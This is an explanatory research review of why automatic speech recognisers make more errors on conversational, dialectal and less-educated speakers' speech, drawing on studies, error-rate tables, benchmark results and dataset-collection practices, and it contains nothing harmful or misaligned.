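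Gaps can also appear because a group is very small. Some speakers in Fair-Speech had an average WER above 100%, and one such speaker can dominate a small group's average. Whisper's highest WER was for a subgroup of Native Hawaiians with a particular combination of traits, although Native Hawaiians as a whole had much lower error rates than Black speakers. Herron and colleagues warn that such narrow comparisons are more likely to lead to wrong conclusions.

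A simpler method is to exclude speakers who are unusual in another respect. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) had 951 speakers after data preparation. Its test of the effect of gender excluded children, non-native speakers and anyone with an ethnicity label. This removes those confounders, but the result applies only to the speakers who remain.

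A control variable must also mean the same thing throughout the data. In CORAAL, a corpus of interviews with African American speakers, age group 2 means 20 to 29 in Washington, DC, but 30 to 50 in three other communities. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) notes that the estimated "age" effects therefore partly reflect differences in place, period and recording conditions. A regression on schooling that used these codes would not fully control for age.

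### Wide differences among highly educated speakers

Another approach is to measure how much WER varies among speakers who are all highly educated. Harrington and Hughes, in *Automatic speech recognition*, used studio-quality recordings of 99 young men from a British corpus called DyViS. All were university-educated speakers of standard southern British English. Each man described a mock police interview over the telephone to a researcher playing his accomplice in a crime. Visual prompts gave everyone much the same story to tell.

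This should be about as easy as unscripted speech gets, yet Amazon's recogniser had an average WER of 20%, and the figure for individual men ranged from 11.2% to 33%. Harrington and Hughes tested whether pitch, resonance, voice quality or speed could predict which men would have a high WER. Only speed had a significant effect, with each extra syllable per second adding about 1.8 points. The slowest man spoke at 4.6 syllables per second and the fastest at about 7.7, so speed can explain less than 6 points of the 22-point range in WER.

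The errors also differed in seriousness. For the man with the highest WER, "Rozzers picked me up" ("rozzers" is slang for police) became "Rose has picked me up". Most substitutions for the man with the lowest WER were minor, such as "because" for "'cause".

These results show that recognition accuracy can differ widely between two graduates with the same accent. A study with only a handful of speakers at each education level could therefore find a gap of several points by chance, depending on who was included. The results don't rule out an effect of education, because all the speakers were graduates.

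The lecturers in India's NPTEL programme, which puts university courses online, are another highly educated group. *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee, 2023) covers 9,860 English lectures by 332 faculty members of leading Indian institutes. It compares YouTube's automatic captions and the output of a small version of Whisper with the existing transcripts. Whisper's median WER was 11.8%, but it reached about 35% in the worst lectures.

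| Group of lectures | Whisper's median WER |
|---|---|
| Female lecturers | 9.6% |
| Male lecturers | 11.9% |
| Lecturers from north India | 10.8% |
| Lecturers from south India | 12.4% |
| Career began in 2001 or later | 11.2% |
| Career began in 1980 or earlier | 13.3% |
| Non-engineering subjects | 11.0% |
| Engineering subjects | 12.2% |

The differences between groups are small compared with the range across lectures, and the significance tests overstate their certainty. Rai and colleagues counted every lecture as an independent case, although each lecturer gave about 30 of them. Women made up 5.4% of the lecturers, so the gender comparison depends on about 18 women who gave several hundred lectures between them. Averaging the results for each speaker before testing, as Herron and colleagues recommend, would avoid counting the same speaker many times.

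Caste is the closest measure of social background in the data. Lecturers from historically disadvantaged castes had a slightly lower median WER with Whisper than other lecturers, 11.4% against 11.9%. One would expect this if a shared education and profession had evened out any differences in speech, but the evidence is thin. The researchers used a program to infer each person's caste from their name, and it was right for only 80% of a sample of 50 they checked. People from disadvantaged castes who become professors at elite institutes are also a highly selected group.

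The result for speed is the reverse of the British one. YouTube's captions had a median WER of 15.3% for the slowest lectures and 13.9% for the fastest. This may be because the researchers calculated speed by dividing the number of words in the reference transcript by the length of the lecture. If a transcriber left out some words, the lecture would seem slower than it was, and every omitted word that the recogniser correctly wrote down would count as an insertion error. Insertion errors do account for most of the gap between slow and fast lectures.

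### Errors that the scoring creates

As with the edited Finnish transcripts, scoring can add errors. Suppose someone says "I'm gonna call her" and the recogniser outputs exactly that, but the reference transcript has "I'm going to call her". The scoring program counts "gonna" as a substitution for "going" and the missing "to" as a deletion. That makes two errors in a five-word reference, or a WER of 40%. One such mismatch per hundred words adds 2 percentage points to a speaker's WER, even if the recogniser transcribes every word correctly.

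"Gonna" is probably a small part of the problem. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four professional human transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL interviews. WER between one human transcript and another was 10% to 20%. Contractions and short forms like "gonna" explained very few of the differences. Whether transcribers kept every "um", repetition and false start explained the most, followed by how they treated African American English grammar. The choice of reference transcript also changed the recognisers' WER by up to 5%.

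If a speaker says "she don't know" and the recogniser writes "she doesn't know", the recogniser has changed the speaker's words, and this should count as an error. If the human transcriber makes the same correction, the error disappears from the score. Rev, the company that produced two of the transcripts, asks its transcribers to follow English grammar conventions while preserving what the speaker said, but with dialect speech they often cannot do both. Correcting the grammar in a reference transcript can therefore hide a real gap in accuracy or create a false one.

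The effect of transcription style is larger in conversation than in prepared talks. According to *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026), word-for-word and tidied transcripts of the same audio differ by 3.7% WER for TED talks and 12.1% for recorded meetings. On the TED talks, Whisper's WER was 5.7% or 7.3% depending on the reference transcript, but it missed 3.8% of the intended words in both cases. A dataset in which graduates mostly give talks and other people mostly chat would therefore tend to show an education gap because of style alone.

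One remedy is to score the output against several reference transcripts. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) used transcripts in opposing styles and concluded that published WERs probably overstate actual content errors by a significant margin. Voice of India, a benchmark for Indian languages, accepts several spellings of a word.

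### A study that would isolate education

Recordings suitable for a much better test already exist in Spanish. PRESEEA is a network of more than 40 research teams who interview people in the cities of Spain and Latin America by a common method. The rules in *Metodología del “Proyecto para el estudio sociolingüístico del español de España y de América”* (Moreno Fernández, 2021) require each team to find equal numbers of men and women in three age groups and at three education levels: primary schooling or none (about five years), secondary schooling (10 to 12 years) and higher education (about 15 years). With three or four people in each of the 18 combinations of sex, age and education, a team has 54 or 72 speakers.

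The equal numbers solve much of the confounding problem, because every education level has the same mix of ages and sexes, so neither can produce a gap between levels. Region is also controlled within each city, because speakers should have been born there, arrived before age ten or lived there for more than twenty years. The conversations last at least 45 minutes and cover the same topics, from the weather to occasions when the speaker's life was in danger. The rules recommend recording in a familiar but fairly quiet place, such as a classroom, which limits differences in noise. The teams also note each person's occupation, income, housing and languages, so researchers can separate education from other parts of socioeconomic status.

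Nobody appears to have published a test of how recogniser accuracy on these interviews varies with the speaker's education. Such a test should start with new reference transcripts, because the project's rules allow teams to draft transcripts with a recogniser and correct them afterwards, which could favour that recogniser in the scoring. Transcribers who don't know the speaker's education should write two versions from scratch, one word for word and one tidied. The researchers would then run several recognisers and calculate each speaker's WER against both versions.

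The main analysis could be a regression of this form:

log(expected errors) = log(words) + education + age + sex + first language + city + speaker

Each name on the right, from "education" onwards, stands for that factor's estimated contribution, and "speaker" allows for individual differences like those among the British graduates. *Transcribing Diverse Voices* (Weilinghoff, 2025) used a related method to study Whisper's errors on recordings from Nigeria and Scotland. The regression leaves out dialect, vocabulary, income and speed of speech because schooling may affect all of them. After estimating the overall education gap, the researchers can add these factors and see how much it shrinks. A large drop would suggest that education is linked to WER mainly through these factors.

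Matching short clips in which speakers from different groups say the same words, as Markl and Lai propose, would also help separate pronunciation from wording. If WER is higher for people with only primary schooling on identical phrases, their wording cannot be the reason. If the gap appears only in the full interviews, grammar and word choice are more likely causes.

One city would not be enough, because its 54 speakers include only 18 at each education level. If WER varies among speakers by about 15 points, as in Herron and colleagues' example, a comparison of two levels would reliably detect only a gap of 14 points or more. With ten such cities, the smallest detectable gap would fall to between 4 and 5 points. PRESEEA's online sample has 18 interviews per city, with ten minutes of audio from each. A comparison using ten cities from that sample could detect a gap of about 8 points, which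 would be enough for a low-effort first attempt.

Even the full study couldn't prove that schooling causes the gap. The project's standard form records where a speaker's parents were born but not how long they went to school, and parents' education probably affects both how their children speak and how long they study. The education levels also mean different things at different ages. In Spain, stopping after primary school was ordinary for people who are now eighty but is rare among people in their twenties, and the few who do may be unusual in other ways too. Interviewers could ask new speakers about their parents' schooling, but it may be too late to get this information for the older recordings.

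The result might not carry over to other languages either. San Martin, Heras and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper and the Seamless family of recognisers on interviews from rural Spain and found that both could transcribe them accurately regardless of the speaker's dialect or speed. If recognisers transcribe Spanish dialects accurately, the education gap in Spanish may be small even if it is large in English.

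## What goes wrong when a model trained on reading aloud hears ordinary talk?

Recognisers trained mostly on read speech make more errors on conversation for all speakers. This can produce a gap between education levels only if some people's everyday speech differs more from the training recordings than other people's. That seems likely, because schools teach the written standard that people read aloud in those recordings. But researchers who study this mismatch usually compare kinds of speech, not groups of speakers, so their results mostly show how an education gap could arise rather than how big it is.

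### How conversation differs from reading

In conversation, people put their sentences together as they talk. A written sentence might be "I was going to ask him, but he had already left," while someone telling a friend the same thing might say "I was gonna, well, I went to ask him, like, and he'd, he'd gone." The spoken version has a restart, a repetition, two fillers and looser grammar.

*Reconsidering Read and Spontaneous Speech* (Gabler, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) also describes how speakers shorten sounds more in unplanned speech, in extreme cases until whole words disappear. Speakers vary their pace too, for example rushing through a familiar phrase and then slowing down to think. In a group they talk over one another, so a recording can contain two people's words at once.

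Shortened sounds make words harder to tell apart, and restarted sentences produce word sequences that rarely occur in writing. Informal words may also be scarce in the training transcripts. For example, in *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026), Josh Talks, an Indian company that collects speech data, reports that Microsoft's recogniser got the English word "actually" wrong 118 of the 182 times Bengali speakers used it in recorded phone calls. The best of six other systems made no errors on the word, so it is not inherently hard to recognise.

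Conversation is also harder for people to transcribe. When someone reads aloud, the text exists before the recording, so the reference transcript is right unless the reader slips. Conversation has to be transcribed by ear, and Gabler and colleagues put the usual error rate of such transcripts at 5% to 10%. In one of their examples, a German speaker mentioned a "Reflow-Ofen" (a reflow oven, which is technical equipment), and the transcriber wrote "offen" ("open") instead of "Ofen". Such mistakes make conversation less reliable for both training and testing.

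### What training rewards

Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all the training recordings:

average error = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

Here ℓᵢ is the error on recording i, and n is the number of recordings. A pattern that occurs in few recordings therefore has little influence on the result. Suppose that 99% of the recordings are of reading, with an error of 5, and 1% are of conversation, with an error of 40. The average error is 5.35. Halving the error on conversation would lower the average by 0.20. Cutting the error on reading only from 5 to 4.7 would lower it more, by about 0.30.

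A large network can often improve on both read and conversational speech, so training doesn't always trade one for the other. But with so little conversation in the training recordings, the network sees only a few examples of each restart, short form or dialect word. If a pattern never occurs in those recordings, handling it badly has no effect on the average training error.

In *Vividh-ASR*, Juvekar, Manohar and colleagues (2026) call the result "studio-bias". They tested IndicWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned mainly on read speech in Indian languages. The WERs, in percent, were as follows.

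| Kind of speech | Hindi | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in a studio | 16.2 | 33.0 |
| Broadcast news | 11.6 | 33.1 |
| Studio reading with added noise | 15.0 | 48.1 |
| Spontaneous speech | 39.9 | 66.1 |

Newsreaders talk much faster than the studio readers, yet their WER was no higher in Malayalam and was lower in Hindi. Added noise raised WER by 15 points in Malayalam but made little difference in Hindi. So neither speed nor noise can explain most of the jump to 39.9% in Hindi. The spontaneous recordings also differ in other ways, since ordinary people made them on their own equipment.

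Juvekar and colleagues fine-tuned a model the same size as IndicWhisper on a mixture that included hundreds of hours of spontaneous speech. In Hindi, its WER was 12.4% on studio reading and 23.0% on spontaneous speech, a gap of 11 points compared with IndicWhisper's 24. This suggests that the training mismatch causes a large part of the problem and that spontaneous speech is also harder in itself. However, the two models differ in more than their data, and how a model is trained also affects its accuracy. When the researchers trained on the same mixture in smaller steps, the WER on spontaneous Hindi was 30.6% instead of 23.0%.

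*Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) summarises an analysis in which adding spontaneous speech to the training data significantly improved recognition of spontaneous speech, but adding read speech did not, even when it was on the same subject. The analysis also found that recognisers transcribed fluent spontaneous speech as accurately as read speech, so hesitations and restarts may cause more errors than the lack of a script. *Bringing NURC/SP to Digital Life* (2022) compared four recognisers on Brazilian recordings, and the one trained only on prepared speech performed worst.

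The drop in accuracy from audiobooks to conversation was already very large in 2021, when Riviere and colleagues tested their ten recognisers. One version of wav2vec 2.0 had the lowest median WER on the clean part of LibriSpeech, at 2.2%, but its median was 34.5% on Buckeye, a collection of conversations, and 81.4% on the CORAAL interviews. Google's service had the highest WER of the ten on LibriSpeech, at 6.9%, but the lowest on Buckeye, at 21.9%, so LibriSpeech scores did not predict which recogniser would do best on conversation.

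### How the language model adds errors

In the older design with separate components, the recogniser chooses its transcript by this rule:

Ŵ = argmax P(X | W) × P(W)

X is the audio, W is a possible sequence of words, and "argmax" means the W that gives the largest product. P(X | W) is the acoustic model's estimate of how probable this audio would be if the speaker had said W. P(W) is the language model's estimate of how probable the words are before anyone hears the audio. The rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

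P(W | X) = P(X | W) × P(W) / P(X)

P(X) is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't change which one wins.

Suppose a Scottish speaker says "I saw the bairn", meaning the child, and the recogniser is choosing between "bairn" and "barn". The other words are the same either way, so only this one affects the choice. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Fit to the audio | Expected frequency | Product |
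|---|---|---|---|
| bairn | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| barn | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0040 |

"Barn" comes out almost seven times as likely as "bairn" overall, although "bairn" fits the audio better. The language model gives "bairn" a tenth of the probability of "barn", so "bairn" would have to fit the audio more than ten times better to be chosen.

The error comes from applying one group's word frequencies to another group, not from the rule itself. If the language model came from a community where people say "bairn" ten times as often as "barn", the products would be 0.006 for "bairn" and 0.0004 for "barn", and the same audio would give the right word. The language model helps with unclear words when a speaker's wording is close to written text. It helps less when a speaker uses many dialect words and colloquialisms, and it sometimes replaces a word that the acoustic model had identified correctly.

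Engineers can give the language model less weight by raising P(W) to a power α below 1. In this example, the recognizer chooses "bairn" once α is below about 0.18. However, a weight that low would also remove most of the language model's help in distinguishing standard words that sound nearly alike.

Riviere and colleagues measured the effect by running two of their recognisers, RASR and wav2vec 2.0, in three ways: without a language model, with a language model at its default settings, and with a language model at the best settings they could find for each dataset. RASR's language model came from a huge collection of web text, and wav2vec 2.0's came from the LibriSpeech audiobooks. The figures are median WERs in percent.

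| Recogniser | Language model | Accented reading | Buckeye | CORAAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | None | 8.3 | 24.9 | 33.5 |
| RASR | Default settings | 6.5 | 27.4 | 36.7 |
| RASR | Best settings | 6.0 | 22.6 | 31.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | None | 7.2 | 32.6 | 55.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Default settings | 7.3 | 34.6 | 109 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Best settings | 6.7 | 31.0 | 52.2 |

At its default settings, RASR's language model reduced errors on reading but increased them on both sets of conversations. The audiobook language model almost doubled wav2vec 2.0's WER on CORAAL. The best settings helped, but they reduced RASR's WER by only 5% to 9% on conversation, compared with 28% on reading. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the settings using the test data's correct answers.

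End-to-end models have no separate P(W), but they learn a language model from their training transcripts that creates a similar bias. If those transcripts often contain "they were" and hardly ever "they was", the network will tend to output "were" after "they", particularly when the audio is unclear. Harrington and colleagues give the change from "they was" to "they were" as an example of a recogniser standardising a speaker's grammar. Engineers can't simply reduce this bias, because the same network handles both the sounds and the words.

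Stranger errors in a current commercial system also seem to come from learned expectations about text. In *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026), Josh Talks describes a Hindi speaker who said the English word "hygiene", which Scribe v2 transcribed as the Korean word for "environment". The two words are related in meaning but sound nothing alike, so mishearing is an unlikely cause. Such substitutions affected only 0.14% of the clips.

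A more common problem was ordinary words that the audio didn't seem to support. Josh Talks counted a substitution as unsupported if no accepted transcript contained the substituted word, no other recogniser produced it for that clip, and it sounded unlike every accepted word. On average across 13 languages, 9.9% of Scribe v2's substitutions met all three conditions. These errors replaced common words more often than rare ones, so unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain most of them.

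### What current rankings measure

Recognisers have improved a lot since 2021, but even the top system on the public leaderboard that Harrington and colleagues cite makes at least twice as many errors on spontaneous speech as on reading. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain how the ranking works in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. In results from March 2026, Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average word error rate on short English clips, at 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large-v3.

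That average gives conversation little weight. Only one of its eight test sets, a collection of recorded meetings, is entirely spontaneous speech. Two are the "clean" and "other" parts of LibriSpeech, and the rest are prepared speech or mixtures. A recogniser with a WER of 2% on seven sets and 12% on the meetings would average 3.25%. The scoring program also removes fillers such as "um" from both transcripts before counting errors, which is fair to systems that omit them by design but makes conversation look a little easier to transcribe.

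A separate ranking uses longer recordings, including CORAAL and company earnings calls, and Cohere's average on it was 9.73%. Some of that increase may come from the length of the recordings, because recognisers have to split long audio into chunks. For German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, the leaderboard uses only read speech, so the best average there, 2.67%, is very weak evidence of how well the system would transcribe conversation in those languages.

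### Large differences among thirteen men

Average scores also hide how differently individuals talk. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) returned to the recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester to find out why the recogniser transcribed some of them much more accurately than others. WER averaged 9.88% but ranged from 3.06% for a man they call Nihal to 32.39% for one they call Matthew. Nine of the men had WERs between 6% and 8.5%. Everyone wore a microphone in a quiet room, so recording quality is unlikely to explain the range.

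Fillers caused few errors. The recogniser, a version of Whisper designed to transcribe hesitations, got 93% of the "uh"s and "um"s right, but only 30% to 56% of the words people repeated or broke off partway through, depending on the type. The man with the most hesitations had an ordinary number of errors, because most of his hesitations were fillers. Matthew had the second most, mostly repeated or broken words, but another man had about as many of those and still got a fairly good transcript.

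Speed didn't reliably predict errors either. The two men with the most errors were the only ones who averaged at least 6 syllables per second, but Nihal averaged 5.7 and had the best transcript. Wormald and Harrington think the difference lies in how clearly people form sounds at speed. Nihal pronounced his words precisely, while Matthew ran sounds together or left them out. Jake had the second-most errors, but many of his came instead from features of his Bradford accent, such as the barely audible "the" in "sit in the park".

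The study had thirteen speakers, and one researcher rated how precisely each man articulated, so these are plausible explanations of individual cases rather than tested effects. Wormald and Harrington think Matthew's speech is about the limit of what a recogniser can reasonably handle, but they did not test how many of his words other listeners could understand.

### Native speakers of Swedish

*You don't understand me!* (Cumbal, Moell and colleagues, 2024) compared native speakers and learners of Swedish on short phrases read from flashcards and on social conversations, some led by a robot. It used three recognisers that are now dated. The WERs, in percent, were as follows:

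| Speakers and task | Google | Microsoft | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, reading | 16.2 | 11.1 | 52.2 |
| Learners, reading | 32.5 | 41.0 | 59.3 |
| Native speakers, conversation | 41.2 | 35.6 | 64.1 |
| Learners, conversation | 42.1 | 50.7 | 66.3 |

Google's word error rate (WER) for native speakers was half its WER for learners when they read aloud, but almost the same as for learners in conversation. This is partly because conversation contains many very short replies, and Google returned nothing for 81 of the native speakers' short utterances. But even for utterances of five to ten words, its WER for native speakers was 11% in reading and 38% in conversation.

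Each set of recordings had only six native speakers, and the scoring probably exaggerated the difference. When a speaker broke off a word, the transcribers wrote the whole word, so a recogniser that output only the spoken part would be marked wrong. However, *Automatic Speech Recognition of Non-Native Child Speech for Language Learning Applications* (2023) found a similar pattern when Whisper transcribed children. WER rose from 8.0% in reading to 30.7% in dialogue for native speakers, and from 24.8% to 33.8% for non-native speakers.

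Both results suggest that tests on read speech can give a wrong estimate of the gap between two groups. Here the gap looked bigger in reading than it was in conversation. For education, reading could make the gap look smaller, since it hides differences in the words speakers choose.

### Phone calls across India

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of everyday speech. It contains 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages, from 36,691 people. Pairs of contributors talked about everyday topics such as travel or farming, with follow-up questions to keep them going, and the system recorded each person on a separate channel. The researchers divided India into 139 regional clusters and took speech from each in proportion to its population.

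Josh Talks recruited the speakers from its own online community, and ten of the paper's fourteen authors work there. In *Building Voice of India* (2026), the company argues that once a recogniser has broad training in a language, further gains come from recording people in particular districts rather than from changing the model's design. That may well be true, but the company collects such recordings and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

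The researchers made the test harder by favouring clips with rare words. They gave a word that occurred up to 100 times a hundred times the weight of one that occurred more than 1,000 times. They also made the test easier by discarding the clips with the worst sound quality. The error rates are therefore useful for comparing systems but are not exact estimates for an average phone call.

#### Scoring with several correct answers

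Indian languages often allow several spellings of a word, especially when speakers mix in English. A Hindi transcript can have "doctor" in either Latin or Hindi script. Bhogale and colleagues therefore gave each clip a lattice, a list of every acceptable form at each position in the sentence. The lattice for the name "Amitabh Bachchan" has six forms of the first word and eight of the second, which makes 48 acceptable versions. The scoring program finds the combination closest to the recogniser's output and counts only the remaining differences. The recogniser can include or omit broken-off words without penalty. According to Josh Talks, scoring with a lattice lowers error rates by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points compared with a single reference transcript.

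The method could favour some of the systems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the recognisers in the test, was given the human transcript and every system's output, proposed the acceptable forms, and then checked its own list. According to the paper, people reviewed only some of the disputed cases, but Josh Talks says native-speaking linguists built and approved the lattices of acceptable forms.

The reference transcripts also began as machine drafts, which people then checked in six rounds. For Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, the drafts came from IndicConformer, another recogniser in the test. It ranked first or second in these four languages and fourth or lower in all the others. This may be because some of its competitors don't support all four, but the drafts may also have given it an advantage.

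#### Results by system

The table gives the April 2026 error rates, in percent, for some of the systems. A dash means the researchers did not score the system on that language.

| Recogniser | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Malayalam | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 | 21.7 | 18.4 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8 | 9.1 | 19.3 | 28.2 | 36.0 |
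| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| IndicConformer | 8.2 | 10.7 | 19.9 | 26.0 | 35.4 |
| Deepgram Nova 3 | 13.0 | 28.9 | 67.8 | – | 45.8 |
| OmniASR LLM 7B | 13.7 | 22.8 | 43.1 | 52.0 | 31.4 |
| AssemblyAI Universal | 19.3 | 103.8 | 57.4 | 107.5 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9 | 44.9 | 64.2 | 97.0 | 49.0 |

Bhojpuri is the most relevant to the question of dialect. India's census groups it with Hindi, but every system in the table had a higher error rate on Bhojpuri than on Hindi, and Sarvam Audio's was about four times as high. Error rates near or above 100% usually mean that the recogniser identified the wrong language or produced words nobody said, which is a different failure from mistranscribing conversational speech.

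By August, a newer system, Indic Transcribe Core, had reached 3.5% on Hindi and 13.3% on Bhojpuri. IndicConformer's published Hindi score had also dropped, from 8.2% to 6.1%, so changes in the scoring may explain some of the apparent progress.

Josh Talks also compared the phone calls with FLEURS, a public test in which people read sentences from Wikipedia. These are the error rates for Tamil, in percent.

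| Recogniser | Reading (FLEURS) | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.4 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 19.9 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 18.6 | 64.2 |
| Deepgram Nova 3 | 24.3 | 67.8 |

Five of the six systems did worse on the calls, even though the calls were scored more leniently. Part of the difference comes from the phone line, and some systems may have been trained on FLEURS sentences. Sarvam Audio did equally well on both, which suggests that a large gap between reading and conversation is avoidable, though it too would probably have shown some gap under identical scoring.

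#### Results by district, speed and device

Average error rates by district ranged from about 4% in Nainital, where people mostly speak Hindi, to 44% in Mannarakkat, Kerala, where they mostly speak Malayalam. Most of the Hindi-speaking districts were below 10%. These averages therefore combine differences between languages with differences within them. Some also depend on very few speakers. The 390 Bhojpuri speakers, for example, come from 99 districts, or about four per district.

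Slow and fast speech both caused slightly more errors than speech at a moderate pace. IndicConformer's error rate was 24.8% at moderate speeds, compared with 27.6% for the slowest speech and almost the same for the fastest. Slow speakers may hesitate more, which would explain why their slower pace doesn't help. Sound quality mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 13.4% on the clearest quarter of the recordings to 23.4% on the worst quarter. Short clips also had more errors. Amazon's error rate was 18.7% on clips under two seconds and 10.5% on those longer than five seconds, probably because short clips give the recogniser little context for guessing unclear words.

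Bhogale and colleagues list device type among the factors they analysed but give no error rates by device. They say only that contributors often used cheap smartphones and had unstable connections. We therefore don't know whether people with cheaper phones got worse transcripts, although the results for sound quality make it likely.

The benchmark has results by income but not by education. People with higher incomes had slightly more errors, perhaps because they mixed more English into their speech, whereas affluent speakers had the fewest errors in the American Fair-Speech results. In India, better-off people's speech may be further in some respects from recognisers' training data, so the direction of any education gap could differ between countries.

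## Why do standard datasets contain so little dialect and colloquial speech?

People talk far more than they read aloud, but few recordings of everyday speech have accurate transcripts. The cheapest way to get both a recording and an accurate transcript is to start from an existing text, and everyday speech has none. Dataset builders have documented some of the obstacles to collecting everyday speech. Others are inferences from how builders work, because hardly anyone has measured which speakers a method leaves out.

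### Where the recordings come from

Audiobooks are the most convenient source of recordings. LibriSpeech takes its audiobooks from LibriVox, a volunteer project, and Multilingual LibriSpeech later used LibriVox recordings in eight languages, including English. *CORAA* (Candido Junior, Casanova and colleagues, 2021) describes the Portuguese part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, along with the other large public datasets then available for Brazilian Portuguese.

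| Dataset | What the speakers did | Hours | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | Read audiobooks | 168 | 62 |
| CETUC | Read newspaper sentences | 145 | 100 |
| Common Voice 6.1 | Read sentences from a screen | 63 | 1,120 |
| Multilingual TEDx | Gave talks on a stage | 164 | not given |

A dataset can have many hours of audio but few different words or speakers. All 100 CETUC speakers read the same 1,000 sentences, so its 145 hours contain only 3,528 different words. The training part of Multilingual LibriSpeech has 161 hours from 42 readers, or nearly four hours each. Volunteers who record whole books are presumably confident readers. Common Voice contributors can choose to give their age, gender and accent, and the TEDx data includes speakers' names and talk titles, but neither dataset records education.

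FLEURS, the multilingual test set, also uses prompted sentences. *Vistaar* (Bhogale, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as Wikipedia text that was translated and then read aloud, with three recordings of each sentence. The wording therefore comes from Wikipedia and a translator, and the speaker contributes only the pronunciation.

Parliaments and lecture halls supply speech that is not fully scripted, often with a transcript made for another purpose. The speakers are politicians, professors and people invited to give talks.

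Web audio is the largest source. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio came with text that was already online, such as subtitles. A collection that size must include a lot of informal speech, but OpenAI has not released it, so outsiders can't measure how much is in dialect. Bhogale and colleagues note that Indian languages make up only a small part of the collection.

*Vistaar* also gives a rough count of the training data available for India in 2023. The team tried to gather every public training set for 12 Indian languages and collected 10,736 hours. Going by the datasets' descriptions, about 91% is read speech, including 6,457 hours of radio news bulletins. Another 8% is university lectures. The remaining 1% is 100 hours of rural telephone speech, all in varieties of Hindi. For the other eleven languages, the collection has nothing less formal than a lecture. Similarly, Brazilian Portuguese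 had 574 hours of public data by 2021, all of it read or prepared speech.

### Literacy as an entry requirement

A dataset of people reading prompts aloud leaves out anyone who can't read them. In India that is over 300 million people, according to Bhogale and colleagues. *INDICVOICES* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) avoided this exclusion while recording 16,237 people in 22 Indian languages. Participants were asked to read some sentences aloud, but those who couldn't read skipped that task and still answered questions and acted out conversations.

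What happens to people who can read but find it hard is less clear. They may stumble over unfamiliar words or give up. On Common Voice, other volunteers listen to each recording and vote on whether it matches the sentence, and two votes are enough to accept or reject it. A halting reading seems more likely to fail that vote, but nobody can check this inference from the data without information on schooling.

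Some dataset builders have recorded poorer and less literate people reading aloud. *Vistaar* includes a Marathi dataset with speakers from a low-income village, urban slums and a university, all reading sentences from textbooks. Another dataset has "semi-literate" speakers reading from storybooks. These recordings add a wider range of voices and accents, but the grammar and vocabulary still come from the books.

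Reading aloud probably also shifts pronunciation towards the standard variety, because it requires attention to speech. The same kind of attention seems to have made Labov's shop assistants at S. Klein pronounce the r more often, but they were not reading, and none of the dataset builders compared the same people reading and talking. The SP2010 project, one of the sources of CORAA, made recordings that would allow this comparison. Its interviewers in São Paulo talked with 60 people for about an hour each and also had them read a word list, a news article and a statement.

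Unscripted collections can have entry requirements too. For Voice of India, Bhogale and colleagues had members of an online community pass a screening task before recording. Members need an internet connection and some confidence with an app to do this, which may exclude some of the people who struggle with written prompts.

### Paying people to transcribe conversation

People have to transcribe conversation by ear, so large projects record much more of it than they can afford to transcribe. *Gram Vaani ASR Challenge on spontaneous telephone speech recordings* (Bhanushali, Bridgman and colleagues, 2022) describes messages that people in rural north India left on a telephone service. The company that runs the service had collected about 11,000 hours of messages and paid for 128 hours to be transcribed. Project Vaani, a Google-funded effort to record speech in every district of India, shows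 the same imbalance in the totals on its website, *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India*.

| Collection | Hours recorded | Hours transcribed | Share transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicVoices (2024) | 7,348 | 1,639 | 22% |
| Vaani | 31,278 | 2,122 | 7% |
| Gram Vaani (2022) | about 11,000 | 128 | about 1% |

Systems like wav2vec 2.0 can still learn from the untranscribed audio, but it can't teach a recogniser how to write a dialect word.

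One pass of transcription is often not enough. Bhanushali and colleagues put their 2.8-hour test set through five rounds of checks. By the end, about 7% of the words differed from the first version, so scoring a recogniser against that version could have raised its WER by several points by counting correct words as errors. IndicVoices has three tiers of transcribers, each checking the one below, and the whole project employed 1,893 people.

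Recording conversation also costs more. Javed and colleagues paid each participant for half a day, however much they said, and aimed for at least 20 minutes of good audio from each. They calculated that recording four or five times as many people for four or five minutes each would have multiplied the budget by four or five. They also had to skip about 40% of the districts for some widely spoken languages, including Hindi, because they lacked the money. A tight budget therefore limits the number of speakers and places as well as the number of hours, and a dialect spoken in a few districts can easily be left out.

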